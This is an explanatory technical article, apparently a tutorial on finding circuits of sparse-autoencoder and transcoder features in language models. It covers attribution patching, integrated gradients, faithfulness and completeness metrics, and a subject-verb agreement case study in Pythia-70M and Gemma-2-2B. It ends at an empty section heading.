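# Finding circuits of dictionary features in language models

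## Circuits, dictionary features and measuring a node's effect

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Language models are networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and much of the interpretability work on them consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular noun. Its nodes are parts of the model, and its edges are the influences of one part on another.

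Researchers choose what counts as a node in a circuit. Early circuits in language models used attention heads and whole layers. More recent ones use dictionary features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network has learned. Each feature is active on few inputs. To build such a circuit, a researcher needs the dictionary, a way to estimate each feature's effect on the output without too much compute, and a test of whether the chosen features account for the behaviour.

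### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to a running total at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For one layer and one token:

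$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current token. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix, the down-projection, to return to the stream's size. The numbers just before the down-projection are the MLP's hidden activations, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

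Each part of the model only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Attention heads are convenient nodes because they are separate terms in this sum and few enough (144 in GPT-2 small) for a researcher to test each in turn. MLP layers were much harder to analyze. Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers, without MLPs, and called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. Later studies often treated an entire MLP layer as one node.

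A head or a layer does many jobs, so a graph with "the layer 5 MLP" as a node shows where part of a computation happens but not what that part does.

### Neurons and superposition

The obvious finer unit is the neuron, one coordinate of the model's own activations. "Neuron" can mean a coordinate of the MLP's hidden activations or a coordinate of a layer's output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any coordinate, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it.

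There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Hidden activations are more likely to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Even so, many hidden neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

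The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, so if there are more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of those that overlap with it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. It is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

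In the smallest case, two non-negative features share a single dimension, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is positive, and if only the second is, $h$ is negative. A decoder that uses the positive part of $h$ for the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ for the second makes mistakes only when both are present, which almost never happens if both are rare. Shi and colleagues note that the best linear decoder misses half of each feature's variance. A network can therefore fit in many more features by overlapping them, but someone who reads $h$ as a single quantity will find a "neuron" with two unrelated meanings.

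Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than this story makes them sound. Shi and colleagues add that they also appear when the features are perfectly orthogonal but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Either way, though, the remedy looks the same: find the directions, and stop relying on the coordinates. (Whether hidden MLP neurons are really the worse unit is a question that researchers reopened in 2026.)

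### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, separately from the language model, to rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. Given an activation vector *x* from some place in the model, it yields the decomposition

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed unit vector, the direction of feature *i*. The number $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and it is zero for most features. The vector *b* is a constant bias. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the difference between the true activation and the reconstruction, so the equation holds exactly even if the dictionary is bad.

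To get the $f_i$, the SAE multiplies the activation (after subtracting the bias) by an encoder matrix, adds another bias, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$. The penalty makes the code sparse. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, on about 2 billion tokens of text. For Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, they used existing SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection.

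A dictionary's width is its total number of features, and its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The Pythia dictionaries are 64 times as wide as the activations they decompose, and the Gemma ones have 16,384 features each. L0 is far smaller, ranging from 5 in the first layer to 160 in the fourth for Pythia's MLP outputs. Gemma has several dictionaries for each place in the model, from which Marks and colleagues chose the one with an L0 closest to 100. A lower L0 leaves fewer features to read on each token but usually makes the error term larger.

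Transcoders have the same shape and a different target. An SAE takes an activation and tries to reproduce that same activation. A transcoder takes the *input* of an MLP layer and tries to produce the layer's *output*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

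where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the entries of *z* are the feature activations. Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty on *z*. Widths can be very large: the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer.

The change of target matters for circuits. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how an earlier feature influences a later one. The influence goes through a great many hidden neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and whatever the researcher measures on one input may fail on the next. A transcoder stands in for the MLP itself, so the route from its input to its output runs through a handful of active features. The cost is that the researcher now studies a substitute for the layer, which may get the right output by other means.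 (A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by letting a feature write to the MLP outputs of later layers too.)

Neither kind of dictionary shows which features the model uses for a given task. People usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but a feature with a clear label may still play no part in the output. Shi and colleagues also cite a control in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. To show that a feature matters to a behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on the behaviour.

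### The indirect effect of a node

Marks and colleagues start from a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. Take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input. The behaviour of interest is the choice of verb, so the metric is the difference of two log-probabilities:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

Let *a* be a node, say the activation of one SAE feature. The researcher runs the model on "The teachers" and records the node's value there, $a_{\text{patch}}$. Then comes a run on "The teacher" in which the researcher overwrites the node with $a_{\text{patch}}$ and lets everything downstream recompute. The indirect effect is the resulting change in the metric:

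$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so that *m* is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. Overwriting the one node changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.05, which raises *m* to about −0.7, so the indirect effect is about 1.6. The model still prefers "is", but by a factor of 2 instead of 10, so the node very likely carries information about grammatical number. A node with an effect near zero either carries no such information or has no influence on the verb, at least when it is the only node changed.

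This procedure, activation patching, is simple, but it needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for each node. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the total on the order of *nk* passes for *k* nodes on *n* inputs. This takes little compute for 144 heads. Gemma-2-2B, however, has 26 layers with three dictionaries each, and 78 dictionaries of 16,384 features give almost 1.3 million possible nodes at every token position. Most of these are inactive on both prompts, and a researcher can skip them because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. But with about 100 active features per dictionary on each prompt, up to 15,600 nodes remain per position. One pair of six-token prompts would then need up to 94,000 forward passes, and a hundred pairs could need more than nine million.

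### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an approximation from calculus. It takes the gradient of the metric with respect to the node, at the clean value, and multiplies it by the distance that the node would have moved:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

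This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. For an SAE feature, it is how steeply the metric rises as the activation moves along $v_i$, multiplied by how much more active the feature is on "The teachers" than on "The teacher". One backward pass, the same computation that supplies gradients in training, gives the slope for every node at once. Estimating every node's effect therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many features there are.

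Attribution patching treats the metric as linear in a node's activation, which works poorly when the metric is curved. The most common problem is saturation, where a node can have a large effect but a local gradient near zero, as *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains. For example, suppose the metric equals the node's activation *a* up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. If the clean value is 3 and the patch value is 0, patching lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at *a* = 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

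Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues use *N* = 10, with α equal to 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. In the toy example, those points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at four of them and 0 at the other six, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2. The true answer is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

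The price is more than a factor of ten. Features in the same dictionary can share a pass. But changing an early activation changes everything after it, so the researcher has to treat places in the model that feed into one another separately, and the cost grows with both *N* and the depth of the network. For the same pair of six-token prompts in Gemma-2-2B, rough arithmetic gives:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
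|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, active features only | up to 94,000 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, *N* = 10 | about 780 | about 780 |

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects for SAE features and error terms in Pythia-70M, on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate in most of the model but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, so they used that method for their circuits.

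Newer tests on ordinary model components gave less reassuring results. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects on each task, as a share of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on a task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3%. For Gemma-2-2B on factual completions, they cut it only from 52% to 41%. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the network downstream of the node, which can't be seen by inspecting the node itself. One GPT-2 attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

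A compromise is to correct the estimates with a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use their remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B's MLP neurons, this left 17% to 26% less error than using all the measurements for checking. Numbers for heads and neurons may not carry over to SAE features, but they are still a good reason to use estimated effects to shortlist nodes and to confirm the important ones by exact patching.

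### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

If a task has no natural second input to patch from, a researcher can instead ablate the node, replacing its value with one that carries no information about the particular input. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, and the formulas above still apply with $a_{\text{patch}} = 0$. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens. A neuron or an error term may never be zero in practice, so mean ablation usually disrupts the model less in those cases.

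Ablation also makes it possible to test a circuit as a whole, and scores for single nodes cannot replace that test. Nodes interact, and Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects do not imply that the nodes will reproduce the behaviour together. Marks and colleagues write *m(C)* for the average metric when they mean-ablate every node outside the circuit *C*. They write *m(M)* for the full model, and *m(∅)* for the model with everything ablated, which is roughly how well it does when it knows the type of task but nothing about the sentence. Then

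$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness is the same fraction for the rest of the model, with the circuit ablated and everything else left running:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness, despite the name, is 0, because nothing of the behaviour should survive without the circuit.

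Suppose the metric is the log-probability advantage of the correct verb, and it averages 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, so its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Ablating the circuit lowers the metric to 0.85, so its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

The two scores need not add up to 1. If a model had two separate mechanisms for agreement, each sufficient on its own, a circuit containing only one could score close to 1 on faithfulness, and also on completeness because the other mechanism would still produce the right verb after the first was removed. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the nodes left out of the circuit make the wrong verb more likely.

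## Subject–verb agreement: computing a feature circuit step by step

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns stand between them. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next word can be "does" but not "do", because the subject is "athlete", not the closer noun "managers". To get this right, a model has to detect that "athlete" is singular, carry that information past four more words, and use it to predict the verb.

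Marks and colleagues used agreement to test their method for finding sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features and error nodes (an error node carries whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct). They adapted sentences from an earlier study by Finlayson and colleagues into pairs that differ only in the grammatical number of the subject. The sentences have four structures:

| Structure | Example of a clean input | Verb choice |
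|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

For the sentence about the athlete and the managers, the patch input is "The athletes that the managers like". The metric compares the verb that fits the patch input with the verb that fits the clean one:

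$$m(x) = \log P(\text{do} \mid x) - \log P(\text{does} \mid x)$$

Patching a node that carries the subject's number should therefore raise the metric.

The choice of pairs also limits what the method can find. If a node has the same value on both sentences, patching it has exactly zero effect. A feature that responds to "managers" in the same way in both sentences won't appear in the circuit, even if it is essential to parsing them. The circuit explains only why the model treats "athlete" and "athletes" differently.

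### Splicing the dictionaries into the model

A language model normally runs without its SAEs, so the features aren't variables in its computation. Marks and colleagues add them by interrupting the forward pass wherever they have a dictionary and replacing the activation with its decomposition into features, bias and error term. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same. But the record used to compute gradients now contains every feature activation $f_i$ and the error term $\varepsilon$ as separate variables, so a researcher can overwrite any of them or measure how the metric depends on it.

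In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues splice dictionaries into the embeddings and into each of the six layers' attention output, MLP output and residual stream. That makes 19 places with 32,768 features each, or about 3.7 million possible feature nodes for a six-token sentence. There is also one error node per place and token, 114 in all. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, which the method treats as a single node. In Gemma-2-2B, they splice dictionaries into all 26 layers but skip the embeddings, for which only a small experimental dictionary existed.

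The obvious way to program the splice fails because it gives every feature a gradient of zero. It computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the features and then sets the error to $x - \hat{x}$, so the spliced activation is $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$ and $\hat{x}$ cancels. For example, suppose the activation at one coordinate is 3.0, with 2.8 from a feature and 0.2 from the error. If the feature's contribution rises to 2.9, the program recomputes the error as 0.1, and the sum is still 3.0.

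A stop-gradient fixes this by treating the error as a constant when computing gradients. Raising the feature to 2.9 now gives 2.9 + 0.2 = 3.1, and the metric's response to that change is the gradient the method needs.

Unfortunately, the stop-gradient also distorts the gradients of everything earlier in the model. Suppose an earlier node pushes the incoming activation from 3.0 to 3.1, and the SAE's encoder responds by raising the feature from 2.8 to 2.85. The real model passes 3.1 on to later layers. With the error frozen at 0.2, the gradient computation works as if the model had passed on 3.05, and the earlier node gets credit for half of its true influence. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues add a pass-through gradient. When the backward pass reaches a splice, they copy the gradient from the downstream side directly to the upstream side:

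$$\nabla_{x^u} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x^d} m$$

Here $x^u$ is the activation just before the splice and $x^d$ is the activation just after it. Features get their gradients from the spliced computation, while earlier layers get the gradients they would have had without the splice.

For the node scores alone, there is a simpler route that gives the same numbers. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i, \qquad \nabla_\varepsilon m = \nabla_x m$$

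so a researcher could run the model unmodified, take the gradient at each activation, and project it onto each feature's direction. Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but don't use it.

### Scoring the nodes

With the splices in place, the researcher runs the model on both sentences and stores every node's value, then runs a backward pass and stores every node's gradient. Each node's estimated effect is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its two values.

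This example uses a made-up place in the model with two dimensions, a bias of zero, and two features that lie along the two axes. Only here, the metric is the advantage of the verb that fits the *clean* sentence, so patching a useful node lowers it. The gradient of the metric at this place is (0.5, −1).

| Node | Clean value | Patched value | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.5 × (−2.4) = −1.2 |
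| Feature 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.3 | −1 × 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Error | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.0) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 + 0.1 = +0.05 |
| Whole activation | (3.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 1.2) | (−2.5, +0.2) | −1.25 − 0.2 = −1.45 |

The effects of the three nodes add up to −1.45, which is also the linear estimate of the effect of patching the whole activation. The two match for any dictionary, because the features, the error and the bias add up to the activation and the estimate is linear. The bias is the same on both inputs, so it has no effect. A poor dictionary moves more of the total into the error node.

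The next step is to discard every node whose effect is smaller in absolute value than a node threshold, $T_N$. Setting $T_N = 0.1$ keeps both features and removes the error node. The effects of the two remaining nodes add up to −1.5, which is slightly larger in magnitude than the total because the discarded error had the opposite sign. Since the threshold ignores signs, a circuit can also contain nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

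The error node's small score may be misleading. It is the sum of −0.05 from one axis and +0.1 from the other, which partly cancel. A real error vector in Pythia has 512 coordinates, so many more contributions can cancel, and a score near zero does not show that the error contains nothing relevant.

The example uses a single gradient to keep the arithmetic short. With integrated gradients, an average gradient would replace (0.5, −1), and everything else would stay the same.

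### Scoring the edges

The surviving nodes form a list, and turning the list into a graph requires a score for each edge. Marks and colleagues define the weight of an edge from an upstream node *u* to a downstream node *d* by an intervention. Give *d* the value that it would have if *u* took its patch value while every node between the two kept its clean value, and measure how much the metric changes. The linear estimate has three factors:

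$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \underbrace{\nabla_d m}_{\text{metric's response to } d} \cdot \underbrace{\nabla_u d\,\big|_{\text{direct}}}_{d\text{'s direct response to } u} \cdot \underbrace{(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{change in } u}$$

The direct effect of *u* on *d* is difficult to isolate because an ordinary gradient includes effects along every route from *u* to *d*, even those through other nodes that have edges of their own.

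In their 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues split the problem into two cases. Some edges connect neighbouring parts of the model, such as the residual stream and the MLP that reads from it, or that MLP and the residual stream just after it. Nothing lies between them, so the ordinary gradient is already the direct one. An edge from one layer's residual stream to the next layer's is different, because the influence can travel straight along the stream or take a detour through the attention or MLP features of the layer in between. For these edges they subtract the detours, each of which is a product of two Jacobians (a Jacobian is the table of derivatives of one set of variables with respect to another):

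$$\nabla_u d\,\big|_{\text{direct}} = \nabla_u d - \sum_{n} \nabla_n d\;\nabla_u n$$

The sum runs over the intermediate nodes *n*.

For example, suppose that *d* rises by 0.9 in total per unit of *u*, and that one MLP feature lies between them. That feature rises by 0.5 per unit of *u*, and *d* rises by 0.8 per unit of the feature. The path through the MLP feature therefore accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the 0.9, which leaves 0.5 for the direct path. If *u* changes by 2 between the two sentences and the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of *d*, the direct edge gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, its weight would be 0.9, and the graph would include the MLP feature's contribution twice, once on the direct edge and once on the path through the feature.

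In the conference version, Marks and colleagues replace the subtraction with stop-gradients on all the intermediate nodes, so that the software treats them as constants and only the direct route is left. The two methods should agree on Pythia, because its attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer. In Gemma, the attention output feeds the MLP of the same layer, so an influence can pass through both intermediate nodes. If every product uses ordinary gradients, the subtraction removes that route twice. Stop-gradients avoid this problem, which makes them the safer method for most current models.

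Error nodes cause one more difficulty. When *d* is an error node, it has 512 coordinates, and finding each coordinate's response to *u* would take 512 backward passes. But the formula only needs those responses after multiplying them by $\nabla_d m$. For a constant row vector *A* and a vector *y* that depends on *x*,

$$A\,\nabla_x y = \nabla_x (A y)$$

and *Ay* is a single number. So the researcher computes $A = \nabla_d m$ with one backward pass, freezes it, multiplies it by the error vector, and runs a second backward pass from the result. Two passes replace 512. This is the Jacobian-vector trick.

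Even with the trick, edges take more compute than nodes, because computing the edges into each downstream node requires a backward pass from that node. So it makes sense to threshold the nodes first and compute edges only among those that remain. A second threshold, $T_E$, then removes weak edges. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia, Marks and colleagues set $T_N$ to 0.1 and $T_E$ to 0.01.

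The circuit's edges have weaker support than its nodes. The edge formula uses gradients only at the clean values, so edge scores are more vulnerable to saturation than node scores, which use integrated gradients. The faithfulness test also does not check edges. It ablates the nodes outside the circuit but keeps every connection among the remaining nodes, including those that fell below $T_E$, so a graph with the right nodes and some wrong edges would get the same score.

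### Combining many sentences

These scores are for one pair of sentences. To get a circuit for a task, Marks and colleagues combine scores over a dataset, using one of two rules depending on the data.

The agreement sentences follow templates, so a given position plays the same role in every sentence with the same template. In the relative-clause template, counting from zero, the subject is always at position 1 and the last word of the clause at position 5. The method keeps the positions separate and averages each node's effect over the sentence pairs. A feature that matters at both positions 1 and 5 becomes two nodes with separate scores. The graph can therefore show information moving from one word to another, which is the main thing to explain in this task.

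In ordinary text, such as biographies or web pages, position 5 has no consistent role from one text to the next. The method therefore sums a feature's effects over all positions in each text, then averages over texts. Each feature appears once in the circuit, which no longer shows where in the text the feature acts.

Both rules can obscure a feature's effects. Summing over positions gives a score of zero to a feature with an effect of +0.3 at one word and −0.3 at another. A feature with an effect of only 0.01 at each of twenty words scores 0.2 and passes a threshold of 0.1. Averaging over sentences lowers the scores of features that respond to a single noun. If "doctors" appears in a tenth of the pairs, a feature specific to that word needs an average effect above 1.0 in those pairs to pass the same threshold.

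### How many nodes it takes

Marks and colleagues varied $T_N$ to get circuits of different sizes and measured their faithfulness on held-out sentence pairs. They mean-ablated a node by setting it to its average at the same position. For comparison, they ran the same method on neurons, which here means coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
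| Feature-circuit nodes that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

The gap grows with the model, from a factor of about 15 in Pythia to about 100 in Gemma. (Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret, and in 2026 researchers reran the comparison with better-chosen neurons.)

The headline comparison unfairly favors features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because the feature circuits include error nodes. The small Pythia circuit that they later read by hand contains 17 error nodes, which together hold about 8,700 numbers, several times as many as the 1,500 neurons. They therefore also measured the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that circuits of any size could reach. Removing only the attention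 and MLP errors did less damage.

The completeness results do not depend on the error nodes in this way. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on the task by ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit, even when they left all the error nodes in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds of ablations in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. So a few features are necessary for the behaviour, and the error nodes cannot sustain it alone.

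These scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit. Early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contain words that weren't in the sentences used to find the circuit. A circuit found on sentences about doctors might have no early nodes for "athletes", so ablating everything else in the early layers would destroy the input before the later layers could use it. In Pythia, whose layers run from 0 to 5, Marks and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on. This is a sensible choice, but it means that the finding that 100 nodes explain most of the performance applies only to the later layers, with the early layers left intact. Getting all the way from the words to the verb may take more than 100 nodes.

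### The circuits that people read

Several hundred nodes are hard to label by hand, so for a case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate, while requiring a faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21.

In the earlier example, the full model's average metric was 4.0 and the fully ablated model's was 0.5, so a faithfulness of 0.21 means the circuit alone reaches about 1.2. The full model would favour the correct verb by a factor of about 55, and the circuit by a factor of about 3.4. Such a circuit might still pick the right verb in most sentences, because the score measures how strongly the circuit favours the right verb rather than its accuracy.

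About 100 nodes explain most of Pythia's performance averaged over all four sentence structures, but the 86 nodes here reach only 0.21. This is partly because many of them are in the early layers, where they cannot add to the score, and probably also because agreement across a relative clause is one of the harder structures.

A faithfulness of 0.21 is enough to say that the nodes do some of the work. With everything else in the later layers held at its average, they still recover about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb, which a set of irrelevant features would not do. It is not enough to say that the circuit is how the model does agreement. The other four fifths could come from hundreds of weaker features that work in the same way, or from a mechanism that the small graph doesn't show, and the score cannot distinguish between these. Marks and colleagues chose the size of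 the circuit for readability, so the labels describe the strongest nodes and may not be typical of the rest. (Researchers who prune attribution graphs face the same trade-off between a readable graph and a faithful one.)

### From the subject to the verb

In the slides for their conference talk, Marks and colleagues show the labelled Pythia circuit on the phrase "The girls that the assistants hate". The nodes fall into groups at three of the six words.

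The circuit has 48 features and 8 error nodes at "girls". The earliest features respond to single words, such as "boy", "woman" and "mother" in the embeddings and "athletes" and "doctors" in the MLPs. Features in later layers have broader labels, such as "plural nouns" and "plural subjects". So the model seems to detect particular nouns first and then whether they are singular or plural. This also fits the observation that the early part of a circuit transfers badly to sentences with new nouns.

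The token "that" has 5 features and 4 error nodes. The feature labels include "relative pronouns", "prepositions and relative pronouns" and "tokens after plural nouns". These features mark the start of a phrase that modifies the subject.

The circuit has 16 features and 5 error nodes at "hate", the last word before the predicted verb. Some of the features respond to the end of a plural noun phrase, and others promote singular or plural verb forms.

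The circuit has no nodes at "the" or "assistants", as expected when the inputs in each pair differ only in the subject. It therefore cannot explain how the model avoids agreeing with "assistants".

Marks and colleagues see two pathways in this graph. In the more direct one, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms in general, regardless of sentence structure. The other also begins at the subject but uses features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in the number information from earlier in the sentence, and features at that word promote the right verb form.

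The boundary features probably carry some information about number that their labels leave out. If a feature labelled "relative pronouns" responded only to the pronoun, it would be equally active in "The girl that" and "The girls that". Its effect would then be zero, and it would not be in the circuit. Since it is in the circuit, its activation must differ between singular and plural subjects. A person who labels a feature from its most active texts can easily miss such a difference.

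Gemma's circuit has the same two pathways, plus features that Marks and colleagues call noun-phrase number trackers. A tracker detects the number of a phrase's head noun and stays active until the phrase ends. One example, in the residual stream of layer 12, is active throughout phrases with a plural head noun but switches off on singular phrases inside them. In "The athletes that the manager likes", such a feature should be active on "athletes", inactive on "the manager", and active again by the end of the clause. Trackers promote matching verb forms wherever they are active, most strongly on the last word of the phrase, where a verb is likely to follow. Gemma can therefore keep the subject's number available along the way, whereas Pythia's small circuit retrieves it at the end of the clause. Marks and colleagues could not tell what another group of Gemma's features represents. These features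 are active almost only on the marker that opens a text, and some have large effects on the output.

The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", share over 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits in both models. Many of the shared features detect both prepositions and relative pronouns. Linguists would describe the two structures quite differently, but the models seem to treat both as a phrase that separates a noun from its verb. The evidence is cleaner for Pythia, where both circuits use a node threshold of 0.1. For Gemma, the thresholds are 0.073 for relative clauses and 0.5 for prepositional phrases. If the higher threshold made the prepositional-phrase circuit much smaller, a large overlap would be easier to reach, because most of its features would only need to appear somewhere in the larger relative-clause circuit.

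The overlap with the remaining two structures is smaller. In "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", the verb comes immediately after its own subject, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's number across a phrase. The circuits for these sentences have early features that detect the noun's number and later features that promote the matching verb. Many of these features also appear in the longer circuits.

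## What the dictionary misses: error nodes and absorbed features

The labelled Pythia circuit for agreement has 69 features and 17 error nodes. Unlike a feature, an error node has no fixed direction to label, because it holds whatever vector is left over on each token. A circuit can fail because the dictionary leaves out part of an activation or because it represents the rest with the wrong features, and error nodes only measure the first problem.

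### Keeping, dropping or freezing the error

Marks and colleagues keep each error term as a node, which can be included in the circuit like any feature. A researcher can instead ablate all the errors, so that later layers receive only what the features can reconstruct. The third option is to freeze the errors by recording them on one prompt and adding them back as constants, even if the features change. Attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time, use frozen errors.

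The choice changes the scores. Suppose that on some prompt the features contribute 3.0 to the metric and the errors contribute 1.0, that these contributions add up, and that the fully ablated model scores 0.

- **Keep:** a circuit with every node has a faithfulness of 1, but a quarter of the result runs through nodes that nobody can read.
- **Drop:** the faithfulness of the features falls to 0.75.
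- **Freeze:** the faithfulness returns to 1. But if the researcher then ablates every feature, the metric is still 1.0, so the completeness is 0.25 instead of 0. If the baseline run has frozen errors too, the baseline rises to 1.0, completeness becomes 0, and the scores no longer show that the errors did anything.

A high score without error nodes is the best evidence that someone understands the circuit, because every node that produced it can be inspected. A low score is harder to interpret, since the features may be missing something or the ablation may have broken the model. Keeping the errors as nodes supports a more limited claim about the part of the behaviour that runs through features. Freezing them supports a claim about only one prompt. Frozen errors also can't respond to an intervention, so if a researcher changes "girls" to "girl" early in the model, the errors in later layers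 keep the values computed for "girls".

Keeping the error term is still common practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices dictionaries into the residual stream in the same way and includes the error term. On each example, only the 10,700 to 31,100 features that differ between the two inputs can get a nonzero score. This rarely rules out error nodes, because an error vector is almost never identical on two inputs.

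Removing the residual-stream errors hurt the agreement circuits more than removing the attention and MLP errors, probably in large part because of how a transformer is structured. An MLP's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so reconstructing it poorly leaves the other terms intact. A residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct the whole sum, so later layers receive nothing that it missed. Gemma-2-2B has 26 of these dictionaries in a row. If each kept 95% of a signal and no layer replenished it, only about 26% would reach the end.

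### Restoring features after removing the errors

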